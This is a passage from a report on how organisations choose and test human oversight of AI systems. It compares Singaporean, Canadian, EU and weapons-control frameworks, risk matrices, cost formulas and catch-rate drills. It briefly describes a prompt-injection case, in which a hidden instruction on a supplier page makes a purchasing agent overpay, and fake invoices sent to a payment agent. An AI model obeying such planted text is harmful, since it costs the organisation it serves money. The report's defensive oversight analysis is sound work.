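None of the cells names a pattern of control. The PDPC assigns one only in a worked example, an online shop that recommends food to its customers. It puts humans out of the loop there because the severity is low, as customers still choose what to buy, although it says the probability of a poor recommendation could be high or low. It gives no equivalent example for high severity, so a hospital that rates the harm from a wrong decision as severe but unlikely has to work out for itself whether a doctor should approve each case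 or only monitor the system.

In a footnote, the PDPC suggests other factors: whether the harm is physical, whether anyone can reverse it or obtain redress, and whether human involvement is feasible or meaningful. Irreversible harm is a reason for more control, but there can be a reason for less when human involvement isn't feasible. The PDPC considers a human in the loop unfeasible in high-speed trading and impractical in driverless cars. Both can do severe harm, so taking feasibility into account relaxes control over some of the systems that most need it. For safety-critical systems, the PDPC recommends that a person be able to take over, with enough information to decide well, or to shut the system down safely where human control isn't possible.

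The PDPC also warns that some risks appear only at the group level. For example, prices may swing if thousands of investors follow an algorithm's stock tip at once, even though one investor following it would hardly move the market. The matrix doesn't account for such risks, because it rates the harm a decision does to the individual or organisation it concerns.

The framework is voluntary and covers every industry, so assigning one pattern of human control to each cell of its matrix would often be wrong. Without fixed assignments, however, two hospitals could use the matrix for the same software, choose different patterns, and both claim to have followed it.

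### Checkpoints for AI agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which the country's data-protection law also designates as the PDPC, published more specific guidance in 2026, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework still treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact, but it lists facts about an agent that affect each.

| Raises the impact | Raises the likelihood |
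|---|---|
| The task tolerates few errors. | The agent chooses its own steps. |
| The agent can see sensitive data. | The task is long or needs careful analysis. |
| It can reach external systems. | It is exposed to external systems. |
| It can change data, or has many tools. | |
| Its actions are hard to reverse. | |

External systems appear in both columns. An agent with access to them can leak data or overload another organisation's computers, which increases the impact. It may also read text that a stranger wrote to mislead it, which increases the likelihood. The guidance accounts for environmental risk mainly in this way.

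IMDA doesn't convert these facts into a score. It tells organisations to choose checkpoints, points at which the agent must wait for approval, and suggests four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
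- actions that the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

The 2020 matrix rates a decision as a whole, while a checkpoint applies to a single action. An agent could read 500 invoices unattended and still have to wait for approval before paying one. The guidance is less clear about small payments. It lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but it also describes having a person approve only payments above a set amount, which the organisation has to choose.

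IMDA accepts that constant human oversight of every agent is impractical at scale, and that approvers get tired and trust machines too much. It recommends short, clear approval requests instead of long logs, training in how agents commonly fail, and regular audits of the approvals. It also suggests letting approvers edit complicated plans instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. It now also recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. Response times are easy to collect and can reveal that a clerk is approving fifty payments at two seconds each, but a long response time doesn't prove that the clerk read the request. An override rate, like an approval rate, can't replace the catch rate.

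According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, the revision also adds the complexity of the system and the use of other companies' agents to the factors that make harm more likely. IMDA recommends procedures for managing changes, because a small change can have a large effect in a complex system.

### Canada's four impact levels

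Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments. It has applied since 2019, and the Treasury Board amended it in June 2025. It covers both software that helps an official make an administrative decision and software that makes the decision alone.

| Level | Expected impact | Typical duration | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Brief and reversible | The software |
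| II | Moderate | Short-term and probably reversible | The software |
| III | High | Ongoing and difficult to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high | Permanent and irreversible | A person |

The directive considers effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, among other things. Levels III and IV require a human in the loop. At levels I and II a department may let the software decide, though it still has other duties, such as monitoring the results.

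Departments find the level by filling in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Its questions cover the project, the algorithm, the data and the people affected, and the answers add up to a risk score. A score of up to 25% of the maximum gives level I, up to 50% level II, up to 75% level III, and anything higher level IV.

If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, such as consulting experts and testing its data for bias, the questionnaire deducts 15% of the risk score. A system's score of 55% (level III) would drop to about 47% (level II), so the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision.

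This gives departments a reason to improve their systems, but the safeguards don't necessarily do the same job as the person they replace. An official might phone a claimant and discover that her employer reported her wages for the wrong year. Testing data before launch can't catch that error, though it can reveal that a program treats two groups differently. Departments also answer the questionnaire themselves, and one that expects to save money through automation has an incentive to score just below the threshold. They have to publish the results, so outsiders can at least challenge the answers.

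### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they have certain listed uses, including decisions about public benefits, credit, jobs and school admissions, or if they serve as safety components in regulated products such as lifts. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

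Article 14 describes what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

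The developer may build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. That organisation must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

An official could have all these abilities whether she was in the loop or on it, but a person over the loop would find it hard to override a decision before it did harm. Article 14 therefore requires more than a nominal reviewer, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could provide a stop button and a training course without knowing how many errors its overseers find.

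The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate, which may exempt many of the most important uses.

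The word "separately" matters because an officer who sees a colleague's approval may defer to it. Suppose each officer would wrongly accept 30% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 9%. If the second officer deferred to the first, the figure could be close to 30%. It could also stay high when they work separately, because a face that resembles the wanted person's may mislead them both.

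The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as benefits and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The AI Act regulates systems before anyone complains, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR gives individuals the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies if a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan can meet that test, but recommending shoes normally doesn't.

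The article allows three exceptions: the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, she explicitly consents to it, or a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. Under the first two, she can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Software may then decide thousands of cases while a person looks only at those that someone disputes. This can leave the search for errors to the people they harm, as Robodebt did, although those people at least have a right to an answer.

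Article 22 has no scale of human control and applies only to decisions based solely on automation, which raises the question of how much a person must contribute to take a decision outside the rule. The EU's Court of Justice addressed part of this question in a 2023 judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied information about a woman to a lender, which then refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, the agency withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

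The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the law's protection, because SCHUFA could say that it decided nothing and the lender might be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

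The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. If a lender refused 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, whatever else was in their files, the score would probably count as the decision. If it refused 60, this would be less clear, because other problems in their files might explain the refusals. The court didn't set a percentage. Its ruling concerned scores that one organisation supplies to another, and it doesn't settle how carefully employees must check their own company's software.

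### If-then rules for weapons

Daniele Amoroso, a scholar of international law, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, give the setting a larger role in their proposal for weapons. They oppose a single level of human control for all weapons. A rule loose enough for a ship's missile defence would be dangerous for a drone over a city, and one strict enough for the drone might leave the ship undefended.

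One proposed scheme for weapons uses rules of the form "if the weapon has these properties, then people must have this level of control". The first group of properties covers the mission: whether it is defensive, whether people chose the targets in advance, and whether the targets are people or objects. The second covers where the weapon operates, especially whether civilians, friendly forces or hostile machines may be there. The third covers how the weapon works. A weapon is harder to predict if it learns its behaviour from data, moves in a swarm or circles for hours in search of a target.

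The required control is one of five levels, which Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the person does | What the software does | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Does not select targets | In the loop |
| 2 | Chooses among suggested targets | Suggests targets | In the loop |
| 3 | Approves or rejects a target | Selects the target | In the loop |
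| 4 | Watches and can stop the attack | Selects and attacks | On the loop |
| 5 | Sets the goals beforehand | Selects and attacks | Out of the loop during the attack |

By default, every weapon needs level 1 or 2 unless states have agreed on an exception for that kind of weapon and use. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest three main exceptions. Level 3 could be enough for planned attacks, in which the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed since people chose the target. It could also be enough for weapons that target people in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, because the operator could still see that someone was surrendering. Level 4 might be acceptable for weapons that only defend against objects, such as a Phalanx gun firing at missiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5 unless the limits on time and area are so tight that a person has,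 in effect, chosen the target.

A rule like this could have prevented the USS Jarrett's accident if it had counted friendly ships as part of the setting. The gun would then have qualified for level 4 on the open sea, but not near the USS Missouri.

Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the British Brimstone missile as evidence that armed forces worry about autonomous attacks. With an early version, crews could choose only the area in which the missile would search for targets by itself. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let crews pick the target with a laser, because the original didn't fit the rules for fighting in Afghanistan. The request shows that one air force wanted more human control in one campaign, but it might accept less against tanks in an empty desert.

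The strict default is most useful for weapons that nobody has thought of yet. The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable by design, and would put conditions on the rest. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, humans would have to select the targets of any new kind of weapon until states agreed otherwise. Amoroso and Tamburrini see a weakness in leaving such decisions to national reviews. The US directive, for example, lets senior officials waive parts of the policy, so a weapon that fails a review today could pass after a change of policy.

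The drawback of the default is that it depends on agreement among states. They have argued for years about what an autonomous weapon is, and if exceptions require consensus, a single state could block one for a defensive gun that navies already use. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that the possibility of exceptions will make military powers more willing to negotiate. That is plausible, but the default would not bind a state that never signs the treaty.

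### A matrix of influence and consequence

Kandikatla and Radeljić assign a pattern of human control to each level of risk, which the Singapore matrix does not do. They rate how much the AI's output influences a decision compared with other evidence, and how serious a wrong decision would be. The second rating depends on the severity of the harm, its probability, and the chance of detecting the error before it does damage. They adapted this grid from an engineering standard for judging computer models of medical devices.

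| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | Medium risk | Medium-high risk | High risk |
| Medium influence | Low-medium risk | Medium risk | Medium-high risk |
| Low influence | Low risk | Low-medium risk | Medium risk |

The scheme requires "human-in-command" for high risk, a human in the loop for medium to medium-high risk, and a human on the loop for low to medium risk. In the scheme's examples, software that schedules a clinic's appointments has medium influence and low consequence, so staff can watch it and step in. Software that predicts which students will drop out has high influence and medium consequence, so a counsellor must review its predictions before acting. A bank's loan software has high influence and high consequence, so it requires human-in-command.

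The grid's categories overlap. Medium risk falls under both "in the loop" and "on the loop", so a system with that rating can have either. The highest category also overlaps with the one below, because the loan officer under human-in-command is in the loop too. The difference is that she can also pause the software if she finds systematic bias. Elsewhere in the paper, Kandikatla and Radeljić write that credit approvals typically need only a human in the loop.

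A more serious problem is that they require a person's confirmation or strict human authority for safety-critical manoeuvres in cars, such as collision avoidance. Emergency braking must happen before a driver could confirm it, so waiting for the driver would make the car more dangerous. The PDPC's footnote on feasibility avoids this mistake. The matrix would need a similar condition that the person has enough time to use the control it gives her.

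The influence rating can also become circular. If a bank adds a loan officer who considers other evidence, the software's influence appears to fall, and the lower rating could justify removing the officer. A bank can avoid this by rating the software as if nobody reviewed its output. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate the scheme with three cases but don't test whether organisations that follow it make fewer harmful errors.

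### A welfare decision and a payment agent

Suppose a welfare agency's AI system estimates that a tenant earns too much for housing benefit, and the agency stops her payments. The system works in a fairly stable setting, with official records and few strangers trying to fool it, but she could lose her home if it makes an error. Suppose also a shop's AI agent reads emails from suppliers and pays invoices of up to $5,000. The shop could withstand a few mistakes, but the setting is hostile because anyone can email the agent a fake invoice.

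The table applies each law in turn to the welfare agency, as if the agency were subject to it. Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote only about weapons, so their row is an analogy in which lawmakers take the place of states.

| Scheme | Welfare decision | Payment agent | What drives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDPC, 2020 | No fixed answer, but the severity favours approval by an official | No fixed answer | Impact, probability and feasibility |
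| IMDA, 2026 | An official approves the final decision | A person approves payments, perhaps only above a set amount | Mainly impact, though the open inbox raises the likelihood of harm |
| Canada's directive | An official makes the final decision if the system scores level III or IV | Does not apply to a private shop | Impact |
| AI Act, Article 14 | An official can override and stop the system, but need not approve each case | Does not apply, because paying invoices is not a listed use | Impact, through the list of uses, then context |
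| GDPR, Article 22 | An official decides, unless a law authorises automation with safeguards | Usually does not apply | Impact on an individual |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini, by analogy | An official decides, perhaps from suggested options | A person chooses each payment unless lawmakers make an exception | Strict default, with exceptions for mission, environment and behaviour |
| Kandikatla and Radeljić | Human-in-command | Human in the loop, if a $5,000 error counts as medium | Impact and the AI's influence |

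For the welfare decision, most of the schemes favour a person acting before the tenant loses her benefit. Article 14 of the AI Act is the most permissive of the binding rules on this point, but an agency in the EU would also have to follow the GDPR. Article 14 might not cover a copy of Robodebt, because the AI Act's recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Canada's directive expressly includes rule-based software, and Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated decisions whether or not the program counts as AI.

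The schemes' results for the payment agent range from no requirement to a person choosing every payment. Much of this difference comes from whom the schemes protect. The laws mainly protect people who had no say in using the system, whereas a shop that pays a fake invoice mostly loses its own money. If the agent wrongly withheld $5,000 from a self-employed supplier, Article 22 might apply after all.

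Most schemes give little weight to the environment. If the shop let its agent pay only twelve known suppliers, into bank accounts that staff had checked by phone, fraud would be much harder. But payments would remain on IMDA's list of actions that may need approval, and the Canadian and EU rules still wouldn't apply. Kandikatla and Radeljić's rating could fall because an error would be less likely. Under the weapons rules, the safer setting would be a reason to consider an exception.

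Suppose the inbox stays open to strangers but the shop cuts the agent's limit from $5,000 to $50. Under IMDA's guidance, the shop could stop approving individual payments if it set its approval threshold at $50 or more. In Kandikatla and Radeljić's matrix, the consequence would probably fall to low and the risk to medium, which allows a human on the loop. As with refunds, the shop would also need a daily cap, because a fraudster could send many small invoices.

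## Choosing and testing the level of human control

Most published schemes leave an organisation some freedom to choose how people control a system, and none sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An organisation can make the choice and check it in five steps:

1. Split the system's work into kinds of action, such as reading a record or sending a payment.
2. Rate the environmental risk and the impact of each kind.
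3. Discard the patterns that the law rules out or that the overseer couldn't perform.
4. Compare the expected costs of the patterns that remain.
5. Test the cheapest one with planted errors and timed drills, and choose again if it fails.

A single rating for a whole system is usually wrong for most of its actions. If a shop rated an agent by its most dangerous action, a clerk would have to approve every order lookup. Darapaneni and colleagues likewise conclude that an organisation needs a schedule that sets the level of autonomy for each class of action, rather than one number for the agent.

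*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) describes an earlier procedure of this kind. It rates an application by how far it can limit what people perceive or do. An app that identifies birdsong rates low and needs no further study on this point, while a self-driving passenger car rates high. For medium and high ratings, the developer assigns the application to one of four levels, from full human control to out of the loop, and explains in writing why that level is appropriate. The guideline's "on the loop" level includes automated lending decisions that people can override afterwards. In this report, those decisions would count as over the loop once a refusal has taken effect.

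Later reviewers can check the written explanation, but a developer could write a convincing one without knowing how many errors an overseer would catch. The last two steps above therefore add a cost comparison and a test.

### Whether the overseer can do the job

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions. She must be able to change what the system does or its consequences (causal power), and know enough to recognise a risk and choose a response (epistemic access). She must also be able to decide on an action and carry it out (self-control), which someone too tired or bored to concentrate can't do, and she must want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions).

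In a shop that pays refunds, each pattern of control makes different demands on her.

| Condition | Approving | Watching | Setting limits and reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Her refusal blocks the payment. | She can cancel a payment before the bank sends it. | She can change a cap that the payment service enforces. |
| Epistemic access | She sees the customer's message and the order. | An alert shows her a suspicious payment in time. | The log records what the agent did. |
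| Self-control | She has time to read every request. | Her shifts are short enough for her to stay alert. | She has a free morning for the review. |
| Fitting intentions | Her bonus doesn't depend on approving quickly. | Her manager doesn't blame her for false alarms. | She doesn't look better if losses stay hidden. |

If nobody watches the payment queue at night, on-the-loop control isn't available then, even if the shop's policy requires it. The shop could hold payments until morning or let them go out under a lower cap. Sometimes a small change makes a control pattern possible again. For example, a watcher has no causal power over messages that are sent immediately, but a ten-minute delay may give her enough time to stop them.

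Gaube and colleagues distinguish failing to notice a problem from misreading it, and the remedies differ. A clerk who misses a mismatch between a claim and the order needs a better screen, while one who sees it but thinks it harmless needs training.

An overseer's intentions can go wrong even when no one means harm. Sterz and colleagues describe a recruiter who must both correct unfair rankings and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. They also warn that an overseer may stop overriding the system if she must write a report each time she does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats skimming as a decision that weighs the effort of careful review against its benefit. Skimming can then be rational even for a careful person if the consequences of a missed defect seem remote.

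Effectiveness is a matter of degree, so these conditions can rule out a hopeless pattern but can't rank two workable ones.

### Comparing the cost of each pattern

The expected cost of an action under a given pattern is

p(1 − c)L + r,

where p is the probability that the action is harmful, c is the catch rate, L is the loss if nobody stops a harmful action, and r is the cost of review and delay. The numbers below are illustrative, and assume that 1% of actions are harmful.

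| Pattern | c | r | Cost if L = $10,000 | Cost if L = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop (approval) | 0.8 | $5 | $25 | $5.20 |
| On the loop (monitoring) | 0.4 | $1 | $61 | $1.60 |
| Over the loop (limits and later review) | 0.1 | $0.10 | $90.10 | $1.00 |

When L is $10,000, approval prevents $80 of expected loss for $5 and is the cheapest pattern. When L is $100, approval prevents only 80 cents of expected loss for the same $5 and is the most expensive. With these numbers, limits are cheapest for losses below $300, monitoring between $300 and $1,000, and approval above $1,000.

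The result depends heavily on the approver's catch rate. If she has too many requests and catches only 20% of the harmful ones, approval costs $85 at the higher loss, compared with $61 for monitoring. She has to catch at least 44% for approval to cost no more than monitoring. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, approval would cost $91.40 and be the most expensive pattern in the table.

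*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this kind of overload. In the model, a reviewer becomes less reliable as she receives more requests, so the best threshold for asking her depends on how many she has already had. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the system down, pause the least important agents or add reviewers. Otherwise a busy week could raise the cost of a control from $25 to $85 without anyone deciding to change it.

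The formula extends the standard cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies to AI answers. In that model, an organisation should review an answer if the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss from a fault. If a review costs $5 and a fault costs $100, the threshold is 5%. This assumes the reviewer catches every fault. If she catches 80%, the threshold rises to 6.25%, and if she catches 20%, it rises to 25%.

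Reviewers can also spoil correct work. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated reviewers for an environmental AI system that was right 92.7% of the time by itself. Reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised its accuracy to 93.6%, but those who were right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%. A reviewer helped only if she was more accurate than the system on the cases it passed to her. Simulated reviewers don't get tired or defer to the machine, so the result shows how error rates combine, not how people behave. A shop can account for wrong refusals by adding their cost to r. If the approver refuses 2% of honest claims and each refusal costs $50 in lost business, r rises by about a dollar.

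The formula also treats each action as separate, although one fault can affect many actions. In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, a purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page that contains a hidden instruction to ignore a rival. The agent overpays by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review. A human buyer who misread the page would probably have made one bad order. For faults that can repeat, L should include every repetition until someone is likely to notice.

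Darapaneni and colleagues allow for this in a formula for the share of an agent's actions, a, that should go unreviewed:

cost per action = c<sub>r</sub>(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

Here c<sub>r</sub> is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread from one unreviewed action to others. If h is 30% of the cost of a review and β is 1.5, the cheapest choice is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. If h rises to 80% of the cost of a review, that share falls to 8%. Unlike the formula above, this one assumes that a review removes all the harm.

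### High risk in both environment and impact

The two ratings from the second step suggest a pattern to start with, which the cost comparison may then overturn.

| | Low impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|
| **Low environmental risk** | Over the loop, with caps, logs and audits | In the loop, with time to check |
| **High environmental risk** | On the loop, or over it with tight caps and an automatic cut-off | Narrow the task, change the setting or don't deploy the system |

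A risky environment leads to more errors and a lower catch rate, as with the delivery robot on the crowded street, so the strictest human control may not be the best choice for the bottom right-hand corner. Suppose a payment agent that could lose $10,000 at a time starts taking instructions from an open inbox. If p rises from 1% to 5% and the approver's catch rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 because the fake invoices look genuine, the expected cost of approval rises from $25 to $305 per payment. Even if she still caught 80% of the errors, the cost would rise to $105.

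Narrowing the task works better. If the shop limits the agent to payments of up to $500, the cost falls to $20, even with the open inbox and the weaker approver. The shop could instead change the setting by accepting invoices only through a portal for suppliers it has already checked.

If neither is possible, the shop should compare the agent with doing the work some other way. If staff could handle the same payments for $50 each, including the cost of errors, an agent that costs $305 per payment isn't worth using. Sometimes the alternative is worse, though. A ship under missile attack is also in the bottom right-hand corner, but its crew could die if they left the automatic gun switched off. Gaube and colleagues list as an open question what to do where meaningful oversight isn't achievable.

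### One agent under several patterns

Suppose the shop replaces its refund program with an AI agent that reads customers' records, sends messages and moves money. The agent sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order, which makes fraud harder. The shop divides refunds into three sizes, using the $300 and $1,000 thresholds from the cost comparison.

| Action | Environmental risk | Impact | Control |
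|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's record | Low | Low | Over the loop, with access only to the customer who wrote |
| Send a routine reply | High, because strangers write to the agent | Low | Over the loop, with an hourly cap and only to the address on file |
| Refund up to $300 | Low | Low | Over the loop, with a daily cap |
| Refund $300 to $1,000 | Low | Medium | On the loop, with an hour's delay while a clerk is on duty |
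| Refund more than $1,000 | Low | High | In the loop |
| Accuse a customer of fraud | High, because the evidence may be fake | High | Not allowed, so a member of staff investigates and writes |

Any single pattern would suit some of these actions badly. If the agent took 1,400 actions a day and a clerk had to approve them all, she would have about 20 seconds for each. She might miss the one $5,000 refund that needed ten minutes of review. If the shop kept a human over the loop for every action instead, that refund could go out before anyone saw it.

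Rating each action separately can also miss harmful combinations. Reading a record and sending a reply are both low-impact, but an agent that can do both could send a customer's home address to a stranger who asks for it. To prevent this, the designer lets the agent open only the record of the customer who wrote and reply only to the address on file. A designer therefore has to consider what an attacker could do with any two permissions together, as well as with each one alone.

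Besides reviews at fixed checkpoints, *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes reviews that an agent requests when it is unsure what the user wants, and reviews that the coordinating software starts when costs build up or behaviour looks unusual. An agent's requests can save effort when a customer's message is unclear, but they are a poor defence against deception because an agent that mistakes a fake message for a real one has no reason to ask.

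Several people may also oversee the same action. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of the system's overall performance, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. They wrote a template for recording who does what. When they applied it to a hiring tool with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility. The shop can avoid this risk by naming one person for each row of its table.

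### Measuring the catch rate

The simplest way to measure an approver's catch rate is to plant harmful requests among the real ones and count how many she refuses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends using known bad outputs, invented failures and replays of near misses. Replays are especially useful because they include mistakes the system has actually made, which a tester might not think of. The payment service has to block the planted requests even if the approver accepts them.

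A few planted errors are not enough to measure an approver's catch rate precisely. If she catches 8 out of 10, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 49% to 94%. If she catches 40 out of 50, the range narrows to between 67% and 89%. At 400 requests a day, planting an error in one of every hundred requests would take about 13 working days to reach 50.

Planting more harmful requests would make the test quicker, but they would then be more common than normal. The approver might pay more attention as a result, and the test would overstate her catch rate. Approvers should know that the tests happen but not when, and testers should vary the errors so that nobody learns to spot the fakes. Someone who doesn't benefit from a good result should run the test.

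Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes recording four outcomes of a review: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts one, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an unclear case to someone else. This prevents an approver from getting a perfect score by refusing everything. Recording the time of day and queue length also makes sense, because an average catch rate of 60% could hide a rate of 80% in the morning and 40% in the evening.

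For a person on the loop, a timed drill tests whether she acts before the intervention window closes. The tester creates a fault at an unannounced moment and records when she notices it, when she decides what to do and when the system stops. The average time can mislead. If the window is ten minutes and she takes two minutes in half the drills and fourteen in the others, her average is eight minutes, but she fails half the time. Some drills should happen near the end of a shift, and some should involve two faults at once. The drills should also test the equipment, because an overseer with a broken stop button has no causal power, however fast she reacts.

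Limits and audits need different tests. A tester can try to make the agent exceed its cap, or add wrong payments to a copy of the log and see how many the auditor finds. The shop should also time how long staff take to correct a fault once someone has found it.

Estimating p requires a separate check, because the testers chose how many errors to plant. The shop can have an expert thoroughly examine a random sample of the agent's proposed actions, without the time pressure of the approval queue.

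### Loosening and tightening control

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as defence, banking, telecoms and government in March and April 2026. Keeping a human in the loop was the "universal current default". Practitioners widely expected a move to on-the-loop control, which gives AI systems more freedom, but it was still exceptional.

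A consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry thought people should always be in the loop at the start. As confidence in the system grew, he said, "we can see how we can incrementally release the human." A defence architect said his country's law required human responsibility for lethal decisions, regardless of what the technology could do, though he expected the law to change quickly in a war.

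These expectations aren't evidence that the move will be safe. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own networks and didn't try to make the sample representative. Some of the same engineers also doubted their ability to test AI systems. An architect who works on driver-assistance systems said that "we don't have trustworthiness at all" except for very limited uses. People may also not follow a default set in policy. Many Claude Code users, for example, let some commands run without approval.

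Bosch and colleagues propose that an AI system's authority and its oversight should match. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test. Giving a system more authority than people can test, contain or supervise creates risk, and controls that exceed what its authority requires create needless friction. A bank in the study kept a human in the loop for every AI system, even though its AI only assisted people. The bank's engineering lead accepted that this held the bank back but considered that acceptable in exchange for lower risk.

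Under the cost formula with the illustrative numbers, approval for actions that could lose $10,000 is worth its cost until p falls below 0.1%. As in the retailer's audit, the shop would need about 3,000 harmless actions in a row to show that p is that low. This would take eight working days at 400 actions a day, but almost three years at 20 a week, so for rare actions, a lack of failures so far is a weak reason to remove approval.

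The shop should loosen control over one kind of action at a time, starting with those whose errors it can detect quickly and undo. It should still send a random 5% of those actions for approval. Otherwise it wouldn't know which ones a person would have refused, and its estimate of p would go out of date. The sample also keeps staff in practice at checking claims, which they would need if the shop went back to requiring approval. Poretschkin and colleagues ask developers to examine whether people could take over the system's tasks at short notice, including after years of relying on it.

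The shop should tighten control faster than it loosens it. A new model, tool or source of data can make earlier test results unreliable, so the shop should return to the stricter pattern until it has tested again. The underwater consultant described engineers who gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. The vehicle went off course after its third obstacle, and its fail-safe stopped it. The mistake cost relatively little because the vehicle was in a controlled environment.

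A falling catch rate, a growing queue or a near miss is also a reason to tighten control. But if the approver is already overloaded, requiring more approvals would lower her catch rate further. Lowering a cap or pausing the agent is better in that case because it gives her less to check.

### Guessed numbers, rights and blame

One objection to the formula is that p and c are guesses, and multiplying them only makes them look scientific. Darapaneni and colleagues admit that the values in their own formula "are not estimated anywhere". An organisation can at least measure c, and a rough figure is often enough. If an approver catches 40 of 50 planted errors, approval at the $10,000 loss costs between $16 and $38 across the plausible range for c, which is less than the $61 for monitoring.

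When two patterns cost almost the same, a moderately wrong guess adds little cost. At a loss of $1,000, approval and monitoring both cost $7 per action. If the shop chooses monitoring and p turns out to be 2% instead of 1%, it pays $13 per action, while approval would have cost $9.

The objection is much stronger for rare, irreversible disasters, whose probability is so hard to estimate that a fixed rule for approval is safer than the formula. Because p and c are guesses, a manager who wants to automate can also choose a low p and a high c, then report that the formula supports automation. Lonkar recommends that organisations set their acceptance limits before they look at the test results, which makes this manipulation harder.

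Critics also object that a cost formula ignores rights. Wrongly refusing a customer's $30 refund costs the shop very little, so the formula might favour a system in which no person ever hears her complaint. She may feel entitled to an answer from a person even if the software was right. Including her loss in the formula helps, but still treats her claim as a sum of money that a large enough saving could outweigh.

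Rights therefore have to limit the choice before anyone compares costs. Legal minimums do this in the third step, and Darapaneni and colleagues treat them the same way, requiring review of certain actions whatever it costs. An organisation can add its own rules, for instance that a person must hear a customer's side before the shop accuses her of fraud. It can then use the formula to find the cheapest way to follow those rules, but not to choose them. Poretschkin and colleagues ask developers to record which affected groups they consulted about dividing tasks between people and the AI, and how they assessed those groups' opinions. Consultation doesn't guarantee a fair result, but it makes it less likely that the people who save money will decide alone.

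The formula doesn't determine who is responsible for an error either. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, enough knowledge and self-control. A clerk who has 20 seconds for each request may lack the knowledge, and if she does, her signature doesn't make her responsible for what she missed. Sterz and colleagues also allow several people to share responsibility, including those who deployed the system. Records of planted-error tests can help identify these people. If the clerk's managers read results showing that she missed most of the planted errors, but changed nothing, they bear much of the blame for the next error she misses.
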